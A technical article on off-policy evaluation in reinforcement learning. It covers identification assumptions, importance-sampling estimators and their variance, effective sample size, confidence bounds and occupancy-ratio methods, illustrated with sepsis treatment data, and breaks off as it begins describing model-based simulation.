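# How far off-policy evaluation can be trusted when a learned policy is tested only on logged data

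## What off-policy evaluation estimates and what it assumes

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well one rule for making decisions would perform, using records of decisions that someone or something else made. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose consequences may appear much later. Statisticians who study medical treatment work on the same problem under the name dynamic treatment regimes. *A review of off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2025) calls OPE one of the most fundamental topics in the field.

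Off-policy evaluation is needed when an algorithm has learned a decision rule from old records and nobody can responsibly try the rule out. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that running it may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal, and give examples from robotics, marketing, medicine and public policy. A recurring example is sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Clinicians in intensive care must decide every few hours how much intravenous fluid to give a septic patient and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained policies for this task and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical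 sense and has to be caught before such a policy is used on a ward.

### States, actions and the value of a policy

Gottesman and colleagues' study of 19,275 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, illustrates the vocabulary of off-policy evaluation. The state is the summary of the patient used to make the next decision, built here from 47 recorded features such as vital signs and laboratory results. The action is a pair of doses, one of fluid and one of vasopressor, chosen every four hours. Each dose has five levels, so there are 25 possible actions. The reward is zero until the end of the record, then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. A trajectory is one patient's whole sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the horizon is the number of decisions in it, here up to 20.

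A policy $\pi$ gives, for each situation, the probability of each possible action. The clinicians' practice, which produced the log, is the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. The learned rule under examination is the target policy $\pi_e$. The value of any policy is the total reward it would earn on average,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\right],$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Gottesman and colleagues set $\gamma$ at 0.95. Over an average stay of 13 steps this shrinks the final ±100 to about ±51, so a mortality of 21% gives the physicians' policy a value of about 30.

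### Why the average logged outcome is not enough

That figure of 30 comes almost directly from averaging the logged outcomes. The average is a good estimate of the value of the physicians' policy, because that policy generated the data, but it does not estimate the value of any other policy. Restricting the average to patients who received what the target policy recommends does not fix this, as some invented numbers for a single decision show.

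| State | Share of patients | Share given vasopressors | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Stable | 50% | 10% | 85% | 95% |

Overall survival in this log is 81%, which is the value of the clinicians' policy. Under a target policy that never gives vasopressors, half of the severe patients and 95% of the stable ones would survive, or 72.5% overall. This is the correct calculation because it keeps the mix of patients fixed and changes only the choice of action within each state. The survival rate among logged patients who went without the drug is 90.5%, but it overstates the policy's value because nine in ten of those patients were stable to begin with.

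When patients receive a series of treatment decisions, earlier decisions change the mix of patient states at later ones. A dose at hour four affects the patient's condition at hour eight, so the target policy would lead to states that the behaviour policy seldom produced. The calculation therefore has to use whole trajectories.

### The target value as a sum over trajectories

Write $h_t$ for everything recorded up to the decision at step $t$. In the formulation of Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a product of three sorts of factor (the notation here is slightly condensed):

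$$p_{\pi}(\tau)=d_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The factor $d_0$ describes which patients arrive, $\pi$ describes what the policy chooses, and $P$ describes how the patient responds. If $G(\tau)$ is the discounted total reward of a trajectory, the target value is

$$V(\pi_e)=\sum_{\tau}p_{\pi_e}(\tau)\,G(\tau).$$

The analyst knows $\pi_e$ exactly, since it is the rule under test, and can estimate $d_0$ from the logged admissions. $P$ is unknown, and the log contains samples from it only for combinations of history and action that occurred. The behaviour policy does not appear in the target sum, but it determines which samples exist. The designers of an experiment set the behaviour policy's probabilities, but when clinicians made the decisions, the analyst has to estimate them.

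Since the arrivals and the patients' responses are common to both policies, $d_0$ and $P$ cancel from the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities, and only the action probabilities remain:

$$V(\pi_e)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[G(\tau)\,\frac{\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi_e(a_t\mid h_t)}{\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi_b(a_t\mid h_t)}\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over logged data, so records from the real ward can be used to answer a question about a hypothetical one. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) prove this identity under certain assumptions in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. In particular, the cancellation is valid only if patients who received a dose in the log responded as similar patients would if the target policy chose that dose for them.

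### The identifying assumptions

**No unobserved confounding.** The recorded history must contain everything that drove both the action and the outcome. Let $Y(\bar a)$ stand for the course of future states and rewards that a patient would have under a sequence of doses $\bar a$, whether or not anyone gave those doses. The assumption, which statisticians call sequential ignorability, is that

$$Y(\bar a)\perp a_t\mid h_t\quad\text{for every }\bar a\text{ and }t,$$

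meaning that among patients with identical records, the choice of dose carries no further information about how they would fare. Clinicians act on how a patient looks and on conversations that never enter the record, so this is a lot to ask. Namkoong and colleagues remark that papers often leave the assumption unstated, and judge that it almost always fails when the behaviour policy is unknown. Nor can the data settle the matter. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical quantity can verify that the record includes every confounder, which leaves the judgement to people who know the disease.

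**Coverage.** Every action that the target policy might take must have a positive probability in the log, for every history that the target policy would reach:

$$\pi_e(a\mid h_t)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\pi_b(a\mid h_t)>0.$$

Off-policy evaluation assumes coverage, meaning that the logging policy gives a positive probability to every response the learned policy might choose. Otherwise, the learned policy's value depends on responses that the log has no samples of. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, notes that in practice stable estimation needs more than this, because the logged probabilities must stay well away from zero. An analyst can at least check the log for failures of coverage.

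**Correct records.** If the log shows the sequence $\bar a$, then the observed course must be $Y(\bar a)$. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) points out that an "action" in a hospital database may be an order and not its delivery. If a drug reached the patient two hours after the time stamp, the analyst credits it with changes that happened before it was given. Each action label must also refer to one specific treatment. The dose levels in the sepsis data are quartiles of what physicians prescribed, so the top level puts every dose in the upper quarter under one label. Rawat adds that one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, a condition that a shortage of staff or equipment could violate.

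These three conditions are enough to identify the target policy's value in the population that produced the log. *Estimating average causal effects from patient trajectories* (2022) states them concisely and obtains the expected outcomes through the g-formula, which is essentially the trajectory sum above with the target policy's actions in place of the logged ones.

**Stability.** The estimate can predict what will happen after deployment only if future patients resemble the logged ones, so that $d_0$ and $P$ stay the same. Zhao lists patient populations, staffing, capacity and clinical standards as things that shift. An estimate that is accurate for a hospital as it was ten years ago can therefore be wrong for the same hospital today.

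### The Markov assumption

Whole histories are unwieldy, and many estimators use only the current state. They need one assumption more, that the state is a sufficient summary of the past:

$$P(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=P(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

This is the Markov assumption, and a process that satisfies it is a Markov decision process. Kallus and Uehara prove that the smallest achievable error generally grows exponentially with the horizon without this assumption, but only polynomially with it. However, the estimate then depends on the chosen summary of the patient. Jiang and Li observe that every assumption made in evaluation lowers the credibility of the result, and the sepsis data give some reason to worry about this one. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters, treated the cluster as the state and learned a policy. When they repeated the clustering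 from other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

The Markov property and the absence of unobserved confounding are separate assumptions, and either can hold without the other. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (2021) studies systems in which the behaviour policy assigns actions at random, with known probabilities that depend only on the observed state, while that state omits part of what governs the future. Such a system has no unobserved confounding, but its observed state is not Markov. Conversely, if an unrecorded factor, drawn independently at each step, affects both the dose and the next state, the logged transitions will look Markov, but the responses to the dose that an analyst estimates from them will be wrong.

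### Statistical error and identification error

An estimate can miss the true value because the sample is finite. This statistical error shrinks as trajectories accumulate, typically in proportion to one over the square root of their number. An estimate can also have identification error, which would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, describes identification analysis as assuming that the distribution generating the data is already known; what one could learn with that knowledge is an upper bound on what one can learn from any finite sample.

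Suppose the severity column is missing from the invented example. The analyst sees that clinicians treated half of the patients and that 90.5% of the untreated half survived, and so estimates a 90.5% survival rate under the never-treat policy. The 95% confidence interval extends about 2.6 percentage points either side of the estimate with 1,000 patients, and about 0.26 points with 100,000. The true rate is still 72.5%, so the additional data narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

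Two studies show each error largely on its own. HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of phone prompts for physical activity, randomised each prompt with probability 0.6, up to five times a day, which rules out a hidden cause of the prompts. The analysis that Rawat recounts kept 37 participants and estimated that prompting people only at home or at work, compared with never prompting them, would add about 55 steps in the half hour after each decision. The 95% interval for that contrast, in log steps, ran from −0.016 to 0.402. It included zero, and more participants would help narrow it. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examines a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Standard evaluation of a learned policy for antithrombotic drugs, which prevent clots, gave a small positive improvement with a p-value of 0.048, and adding an intermediate reward lowered the p-value to 0.0002. The study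 attributes the apparent gain to confounding, which more patients would not have removed and which the p-value does not reflect, because it measures only statistical error.

Missing coverage also causes identification error. ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from MIMIC-III, has 713 states and 25 actions. Its builders estimated what follows an action in a given state only if clinicians had taken it there more than 20 times, which leaves 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) calculates the value of choosing treatments uniformly at random, on a scale where survival counts as 1 and death as 0. The value is 0.78 if each rare action works like the average of the common ones in its state, and 0.01 if rare actions lead to death. Both assumptions are consistent with every transition the builders estimated. The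 cutoff does blur the line between the two sorts of error, because it excludes actions that clinicians took only a few times, which is a problem of sample size, along with actions they never took.

### Evaluating a policy and finding the best one

All of this concerns evaluating a single policy fixed in advance, which is easier than searching for the best one. The log must cover the actions of the policy being evaluated, but finding the best of all possible policies requires, in Rawat's account, coverage of every action after every history, because any of them might turn out to be optimal. A search that picks the highest of many noisy estimates also tends to pick one that is too high, so reusing the data that helped choose a policy to evaluate it tends to overestimate its value. Jiang and Li therefore require that the target policy not depend on the trajectories used to evaluate it, which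 in practice means holding some trajectories back.

A search also always returns a policy, even when the data don't favour one. Rawat describes an analysis of 138 children in a trial of treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The fitted rule recommended either medication or behavioural therapy as the first treatment, depending on whether the child had taken medication before, but every 90% interval for the difference between the two contained zero. Restricting the search to a short list of candidates does not necessarily solve this problem. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) proves that, in the worst case, choosing well from a list needs at least as much data as evaluating a policy. Some lists are easy to choose from, such as one where every policy has the same value and any choice will do.

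### Three families of estimator

Kallus and Uehara sort the methods for estimating a fixed policy's value into three families. Importance sampling reweights the logged outcomes by how likely the target policy was to take the logged actions, relative to the behaviour policy. Model-based methods, also called direct methods, use the log to fit either the patients' responses or the expected future reward, and compute the target policy's value from the fit. Doubly robust estimators start from a fitted value and correct it with the reweighted errors of that fit. The choice among them affects statistical error considerably, but Namkoong and colleagues point out that neither the outcome model nor the weights can correct the bias from an unobserved confounder. Zhao advises treating agreement between estimators as a diagnostic, since methods that share an assumption can agree on a wrong answer.

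## Importance sampling: reweighting logged outcomes

Importance sampling gives each logged trajectory a weight and averages the weighted outcomes. A patient gets a large weight if the target policy would often choose their treatment but clinicians seldom chose it. The method is attractive mainly because it needs no model of how patients respond to drugs. Its main weakness is that a handful of patients can determine the whole estimate.

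### The trajectory-wise estimator

Suppose the log holds $n$ trajectories. Let

$$w_{i,t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_{i,k}\mid h_{i,k})}{\pi_b(a_{i,k}\mid h_{i,k})}$$

be the weight of trajectory $i$ up to step $t$, and write $w_i$ for its weight over the whole trajectory. If $G_i$ is the trajectory's discounted total reward, the estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iG_i.$$

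In the invented vasopressor log, clinicians withheld the drug from 10% of severe patients and 90% of stable ones. To evaluate the never-treat policy, each untreated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, each untreated stable patient gets 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, and every treated patient gets zero. Among 1,000 patients, 50 severe ones went untreated and 25 of them survived, while 450 stable ones went untreated and on average 427.5 survived. The weighted number of survivors is 25/0.1 + 427.5/0.9 = 725, or 72.5% of 1,000, which is the correct survival rate under the policy.

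The same thing happens with whole trajectories, because $w=p_{\pi_e}(\tau)/p_{\pi_b}(\tau)$ and so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[wG]=\sum_{\tau}p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,G(\tau)=\sum_{\tau}p_{\pi_e}(\tau)\,G(\tau)=V(\pi_e).$$

The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many hypothetical logs equals the true value. This result requires the true behaviour probabilities. It also requires coverage, because otherwise the first sum leaves out trajectories that the target policy would produce. Setting $G=1$ shows that the weights should average 1, which the analyst can easily check.

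Being right on average is little comfort to someone who has only one log. The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{IS}})=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w^2G^2]-V(\pi_e)^2}{n},$$

and the squared weight in it causes most of the trouble.

### Per-decision and weighted estimators

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, set out the standard variants. Their per-decision estimator starts from the observation that a reward at hour eight cannot depend on a dose at hour twelve, so its weight should not either:

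$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}w_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}.$$

Dropping the ratios that come after a reward leaves the expectation unchanged. Given any history, the next ratio averages $\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid h)\,\pi_e(a\mid h)/\pi_b(a\mid h)=\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid h)=1$, and the same holds for every ratio after it. The per-decision estimator is therefore also unbiased, and it usually has less variance. It offers no advantage when the only reward comes at the end, as in the usual sepsis set-up, because that reward is still multiplied by every ratio.

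Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_{i}w_iG_i}{\sum_{i}w_i}.$$

The WIS estimate is a weighted average of observed returns, so it cannot fall outside their range. A huge weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which limits its effect. However, WIS is biased in finite samples. If only one trajectory has a non-zero weight, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome, however unrepresentative the patient. The bias disappears as the log grows, and WIS is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value.

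In the weighted per-decision estimator of Precup and colleagues, the numerator is the double sum from the per-decision formula, and the denominator is the sum of all the discounted step weights. They describe this as consistent, but there is a problem with the formula. When the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the average reward per step, whereas the value is the total over the trajectory. A version that avoids this, which Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, write out, normalises separately at each step:

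$$\hat V_{\text{step-WIS}}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{\sum_i w_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}}{\sum_i w_{i,t}}.$$

Precup and colleagues compared the estimators on 100 randomly generated decision processes, each with 100 states and two actions. The target policy chose the first action 80% of the time. They used two behaviour policies, one that chose the first action half the time and one that chose it 20% of the time. With up to 1,000 trajectories, ordinary importance sampling was noisy and converged slowly, and WIS did much better. The per-decision estimator was fairly efficient in the long run under the first behaviour policy but converged slowly under the second. Their weighted per-decision estimator did poorly under both, which surprised them. The missing factor in its formula may be the reason.

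### Variance and the horizon

A learned policy typically recommends a single action in each state. A trajectory then has zero weight unless the clinicians took the recommended action at every step. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, with 13 decisions each on average. If every patient had exactly 13 decisions and clinicians chose the recommended action half the time, one trajectory in $2^{13}=8{,}192$ would match throughout, and the expected number of matches in the test set would be about 0.5. At 70% agreement per step, it would be about 37.

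| Agreement per step | Second moment of the weights | Expected matches among 3,855 | Standard error of the survival estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8,192 | 0.5 | 130 percentage points |
| 70% | 103 | 37 | 15 points |
| 90% | 3.9 | 980 | 2.6 points |

The second moment is the average squared weight, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w^2]$. If clinicians agree with the policy with probability $p$ at each step, a trajectory of $H$ steps matches with probability $p^H$, and a matching trajectory has weight $1/p^H$. The average squared weight is then $p^H\times(1/p^H)^2=1/p^H$. The last column applies the variance formula to ordinary importance sampling, for a policy under which 80% of patients would survive. A standard error of 130 points makes the estimate worthless, because the true value must lie between 0 and 100. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 16 million patients at 50% agreement,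 and about 205,000 at 70%.

The same exponential growth occurs when policies randomise. If each step multiplies the second moment by $m=\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)^2/\pi_b(a\mid s)$, the total after $H$ steps is $m^H$, and $m$ exceeds 1 whenever the policies differ. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) expresses the second moment as a Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and derives a confidence bound that widens as the divergence grows. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) coined the term "curse of horizon" for the exponential growth in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, and note that WIS reduces the variance but does not, in general, stop it growing exponentially. At 70% agreement, WIS would reduce the standard error from 15 points to about 6.5, the same as one would get from 37 ordinary patients. That is probably too large to tell a good sepsis policy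 from current practice.

The real log produced somewhat fewer matches than the 70% row, and the patients who matched were not typical. Gottesman and colleagues found an average of 25 patients with non-zero weight under their learned policy. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, since a short trajectory has fewer chances to diverge from the policy. Even a policy that always takes the clinicians' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 steps. The resulting estimates mostly describe people who were discharged or died quickly. Some studies therefore use a per-horizon version of WIS, which handles a mix of long and short stays better but can't make up for a lack of long matching trajectories in the log.

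A common remedy is to soften the policy. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) evaluate a version that takes the recommended action with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws an action from the estimated clinicians' policy. A disagreement then multiplies the weight by 0.1 instead of by zero. In the 70% example, this cuts the second moment from 103 to about 48. But over 13 decisions, the chance that the softened policy never draws from the clinicians' policy is $0.9^{13}$, or about 25%, so about three in four patients would have at least one decision drawn from current practice. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence for deploying the original policy than for deploying the softened one.

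### Effective sample size

The number of trajectories in a log reveals little about how many of them an estimate really uses. The standard measure is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single trajectory has all the weight. Here is an invented log in which one weight dominates.

| Trajectory | Weight | Squared weight | Outcome |
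|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.01 | Survived |
| B | 0.2 | 0.04 | Died |
| C | 0.3 | 0.09 | Survived |
| D | 0.4 | 0.16 | Died |
| E | 9.0 | 81.00 | Survived |
| Total | 10.0 | 81.30 | |

The effective sample size is $10^2/81.3\approx1.23$. WIS gives a survival rate of 9.4/10 = 94%, and would have given 4% if patient E had died. Ordinary importance sampling gives 9.4/5 = 188%, which is impossible.

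All five weights are non-zero, so counting the patients with non-zero weights gives five. Gottesman and colleagues use the term "effective sample size" for this count, so their 25 is an upper limit on the ESS in the formula. The two measures are equal only when all the non-zero weights are equal, as in the 70% example, where both are about 37. Otherwise, the ESS is smaller. Readers comparing published figures need to know which measure each one reports.

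A large ESS is not sufficient evidence either, because the formula uses only the weights in the log. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 has a weight of 900 and all the others have a weight of 0.1, so that the average is about 1. A log of 200 trajectories has an 82% chance of containing none of the heavy ones. In that case, all the weights are equal and the ESS is 200, even though the log is missing the trajectories that account for 90% of the target policy's value calculation. The average weight reveals the problem because it is 0.1 instead of close to 1, so an analyst should report it alongside the ESS.

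### When the analyst must estimate the behaviour policy

When clinicians made the logged decisions, the analyst has to fit a model of their choices and use its probabilities in the denominators of the weights. The estimator is then no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, and small errors in the probabilities compound over steps. If the true probability of each logged action is 0.50 and the model gives 0.55, the weight after 13 steps is 29% of its correct value. WIS cancels an error that is the same for every patient, but not one that varies with severity, which is more likely because the sickest patients are fewer and their treatment is harder to predict.

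Raghu and colleagues measured the effect, first on a simulated map where an agent could move in four directions or stay put, with a horizon of 15. They compared WIS under the true behaviour probabilities with WIS under estimated ones. An average error of only 0.06 in the probabilities could change the estimated value by more than 50%.

They then measured calibration, or how closely a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, on sepsis records with 25 possible treatments. A model can predict the most likely treatment correctly and still be badly calibrated. Their measure was total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Between the least and most severely ill patients, the average distance rose from 0.213 to 0.426 for a neural network and from 0.129 to 0.199 for a nearest-neighbour model, which uses the treatments that similar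 patients received. The comparison may favour the nearest-neighbour model, because the reference distribution also came from nearest neighbours, in held-out data.

Raghu and colleagues also ran a test without that weakness. They split the patients into two groups, used one group's records to estimate the value of the other group's treatment policy, and compared the estimate with the average of that other group's actual outcomes. With a random split, the mean squared error of per-horizon WIS was 4.04 with the neural network and 2.48 with nearest neighbours. When they made the groups differ in vasopressor use, the errors were 4.65 and 2.04. This is fairly good evidence that calibration matters. However, both versions of the test were easy, because the two groups' policies were much closer to each other than a learned policy often is to clinical practice.

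Using estimated probabilities does not always make the result worse. In *Lecture 12*, Wang and Zhang (2021) show that for a single decision with a few possible actions, dividing by the observed frequency of each action gives the same answer as averaging the outcomes action by action. Problems arise when a flexible model has to predict rare choices from many variables. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* reports an effective sample size of 0.21%, or about 94 of its 44,894 stroke patients, even with only two decisions per trajectory. The rarest of the six treatments went to 1.7% of patients and the most common to 58.9%. The study ruled out importance sampling for its main analysis.

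Smoothing a behaviour model's probabilities tends to shrink the largest weights, and so raise the ESS, whether or not it makes the probabilities more accurate. A larger ESS is therefore a weak reason to prefer one model, but Sun and Tang report only nearest-neighbour results because the neural network's ESS was low. They selected among nearest-neighbour models mainly by how well each one ranked the treatments, and acknowledge that the field has no accepted standard for judging an estimated behaviour policy. Ranking is a poor guide here because a model can put every treatment in the right order and still give all of them the wrong probabilities.

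### Confidence bounds

Before trying a policy, a hospital would like not just a point estimate but a figure that the policy's value exceeds with, say, 95% confidence. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive such a lower bound for finite samples. The usual inequalities give loose bounds because they depend on the largest possible weighted return. In a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem, that maximum was about $10^{9.4}$, but the largest weighted return in 100,000 simulated trajectories was only 316, and the average was 0.191.

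Their solution is to cut every weighted return $X_i=w_iG_i$ down to a threshold $c$. If returns are non-negative, this can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the shortened values is also a lower bound for the policy. With $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$, the policy's value is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no less than

$$\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\,\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(Y)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

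A low threshold $c$ discards value, while a high one increases the last term. Thomas and colleagues choose $c$ using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. For mountain car, where returns lie between 0 and 1, their bound was 0.154, compared with −5,831,000 from Hoeffding's inequality, −129,703 from an inequality that also uses the sample variance, and 0.055 from one based on the largest observed value.

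The method is a great improvement, but it needs a lot of data. In the 70% example with 3,855 patients, even an estimate equal to the true survival rate of 80% would have a 95% lower bound of about 17%, which is too low for a hospital to act on. The guarantee also assumes that the weights are correct, which is true when engineers designed the behaviour policy but not when an analyst estimated it.

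Practitioners have mostly responded by accepting approximate intervals. Jiang and Li remark that strict ones are usually too pessimistic and that people use normal approximations instead. A popular alternative is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the logged trajectories, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies among them. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that the bootstrap needs about an order of magnitude less data than the strict inequalities. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tested a bootstrap bound on samples of 20 to 2,000 draws from a gamma distribution, which they describe as having a heavy tail similar to that of weighted returns. The bound was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended. This is weaker evidence that the bootstrap is safe than it looks, because the second moment of that gamma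 distribution is only 1.5 times the squared mean, while the ratio for the weights in the 70% example is 103.

When few weights are non-zero, the bootstrap can be badly misleading, because it can only redraw patients who are already in the log. If only 25 patients have non-zero weights, all equal, and all 25 survived, every bootstrap sample that includes any of them gives a survival rate of 100% under WIS, so the interval has no width. An ordinary binomial calculation gives a 95% lower bound of 89% for 25 survivors out of 25, and 22% for two out of two.

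One of the sepsis policies that Sun and Tang tested comes close to this second case. On a scale where survival counts as 100 and death as 0, its estimated value was 96.88 (95% bootstrap interval 91.58 to 99.89), compared with 94.09 for clinicians. Its ESS was 2.19. About 94% of the patients in the data survived, so two patients picked at random would both have survived about 88% of the time. We would therefore expect a similarly high score from a policy with no merit and almost no matching patients. Sun and Tang flag the policy because its ESS is below their cutoff, though they chose the cutoffs by hand.

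Other methods can also tighten the bound. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a bound based on WIS that beat its main competitors in their experiments, but it works only for problems with a single decision. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) bounds the policy's value using the set of value functions that fit the data, instead of trajectory weights. This bound is tighter because it assumes that the true value function belongs to a particular class. Each bound also covers only one policy. If an analyst tests two policies, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one passes wrongly can reach 10%, which is why Thomas and colleagues reserve most of the data for a single final test.

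### State-occupancy ratios

The product of ratios is large because it compares whole sequences of actions. Often the sequence matters less than where it leads. Two patients may reach the same condition by different treatments, and if the state is a sufficient summary of the past, what happens next does not depend on how they got there. Liu and colleagues use this to reweight single steps. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, which is the policy's occupancy of that state. Then, for a process that continues indefinitely,

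$$(1-\gamma)\,V(\pi_e)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\pi_b}}\left[\frac{d_{\pi_e}(s)}{d_{\pi_b}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\cdot r(s,a)\right].$$

The weight is now one state ratio times one action ratio, whatever the horizon.

In their example, an agent moves one place at each step around a ring of states. The behaviour policy moves clockwise with probability $\rho$, and the target policy moves anticlockwise with the same probability. If $\rho$ is 0.7, each step multiplies the second moment of the trajectory weight by 1.76, so it reaches about 1,580 after 13 steps. But in the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so all the state ratios are 1, and the second moment of the new weight stays at 1.76 for any horizon.

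In most problems nobody knows the state ratios, and the analyst has to estimate them. Liu and colleagues rely on a balance condition. In the long run, the weighted flow of trajectories into each state must equal the weight of the state itself. Writing $\omega(s)$ for the candidate state ratio, this means that in the undiscounted case

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\left(\omega(s)\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-\omega(s')\right)f(s')\right]=0$$

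for every function $f$ of the next state $s'$. The algorithm searches for the function $f$ that reveals the worst violation, and adjusts $\omega$ to make that violation as small as possible. The discounted case adds a term for the starting states.

This method requires strong conditions. The balance equation must have only one solution, and the behaviour policy must visit every state. The functions $f$, known as critics, must be varied enough to detect any wrong $\omega$, or the algorithm may settle on ratios that only appear balanced. Most importantly, the state must be Markov. If the state recorded the patient's entire history, only one sequence of treatments could lead to it, and the state ratio would again be the product of action ratios. The method improves on that product only by treating different histories as equivalent. The estimate is biased if they are not, which may well happen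 when an analyst sorts intensive-care patients into a few hundred clusters.

Even when the state is well chosen, the ratios can be large. For a finite horizon, Wang and Zhang give a bound on the mean squared error that grows with the cube of the horizon, divided by the number of trajectories. This is far better than exponential growth, but the bound also contains the largest state and action ratios. Clinicians rarely leave a patient in shock without vasopressors for a day, so a policy that did so would spend much of its time in states the log hardly contains.

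The DICE methods developed the idea further. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) explain in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* that DualDICE estimates ratios for state-action pairs without using the behaviour policy's probabilities, and that GenDICE and GradientDICE extend the approach to long-run averages. Not needing those probabilities removes the calibration problem, which is an advantage with clinical records. The methods still depend on a suitable set of critics. One typical guarantee requires the critics to include, up to scale, the imbalance that each candidate ratio would leave, which van der Laan and Kallus consider quite restrictive.

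Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation estimates the weights without a critic. It first gives every logged state and action a weight of 1. In each round, it moves the weighted data one step forward under the target policy, mixes in the starting states, and fits new weights to the result. With unlimited data and a class of models that contains the true ratio, each round multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0.95$, about 90 rounds would reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. The proof requires no assumption about how well the models fit the intermediate rounds, which is the main advance over earlier fitted methods.

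The new method requires the log to cover the starting states and the steps that follow, though a variant gives a conservative lower bound without this coverage if rewards are non-negative. The true ratio must also be positive wherever there are data. A policy that recommends a single action per state violates this, because its ratio is zero for every other action. Van der Laan and Kallus allow the analyst to discard the data outside the target policy's reach when that region is known. For a deterministic sepsis policy, this would mean keeping only the individual decisions on which clinicians agreed with it. At 50% agreement, about half of the logged decisions would remain, whereas only about one 13-step trajectory in 8,192 would match the policy at every step.

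## Model-based estimates and fitted Q-evaluation

Importance sampling gives little or no weight to patients whose treatment departed from the target policy. Direct methods use those patients' records too. They estimate how patients respond to each action and use those estimates to calculate what the target policy would achieve. The first calculation of 72.5% for the never-treat policy, which used the survival rates in each state, was a direct estimate. For a sequence of decisions, the analyst can either simulate the policy in a fitted model or run a series of regressions.

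### Simulating the policy in a fitted model

The model-based procedure, as *Bootstrapping with Models* describes it, has four steps.

1. Estimate how often trajectories begin in each state.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ and the average rewards $\hat r(s,a)$. With few states, $\hat P$ is simply the fraction of times that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$. With many, the analyst fits a regression or a neural network.
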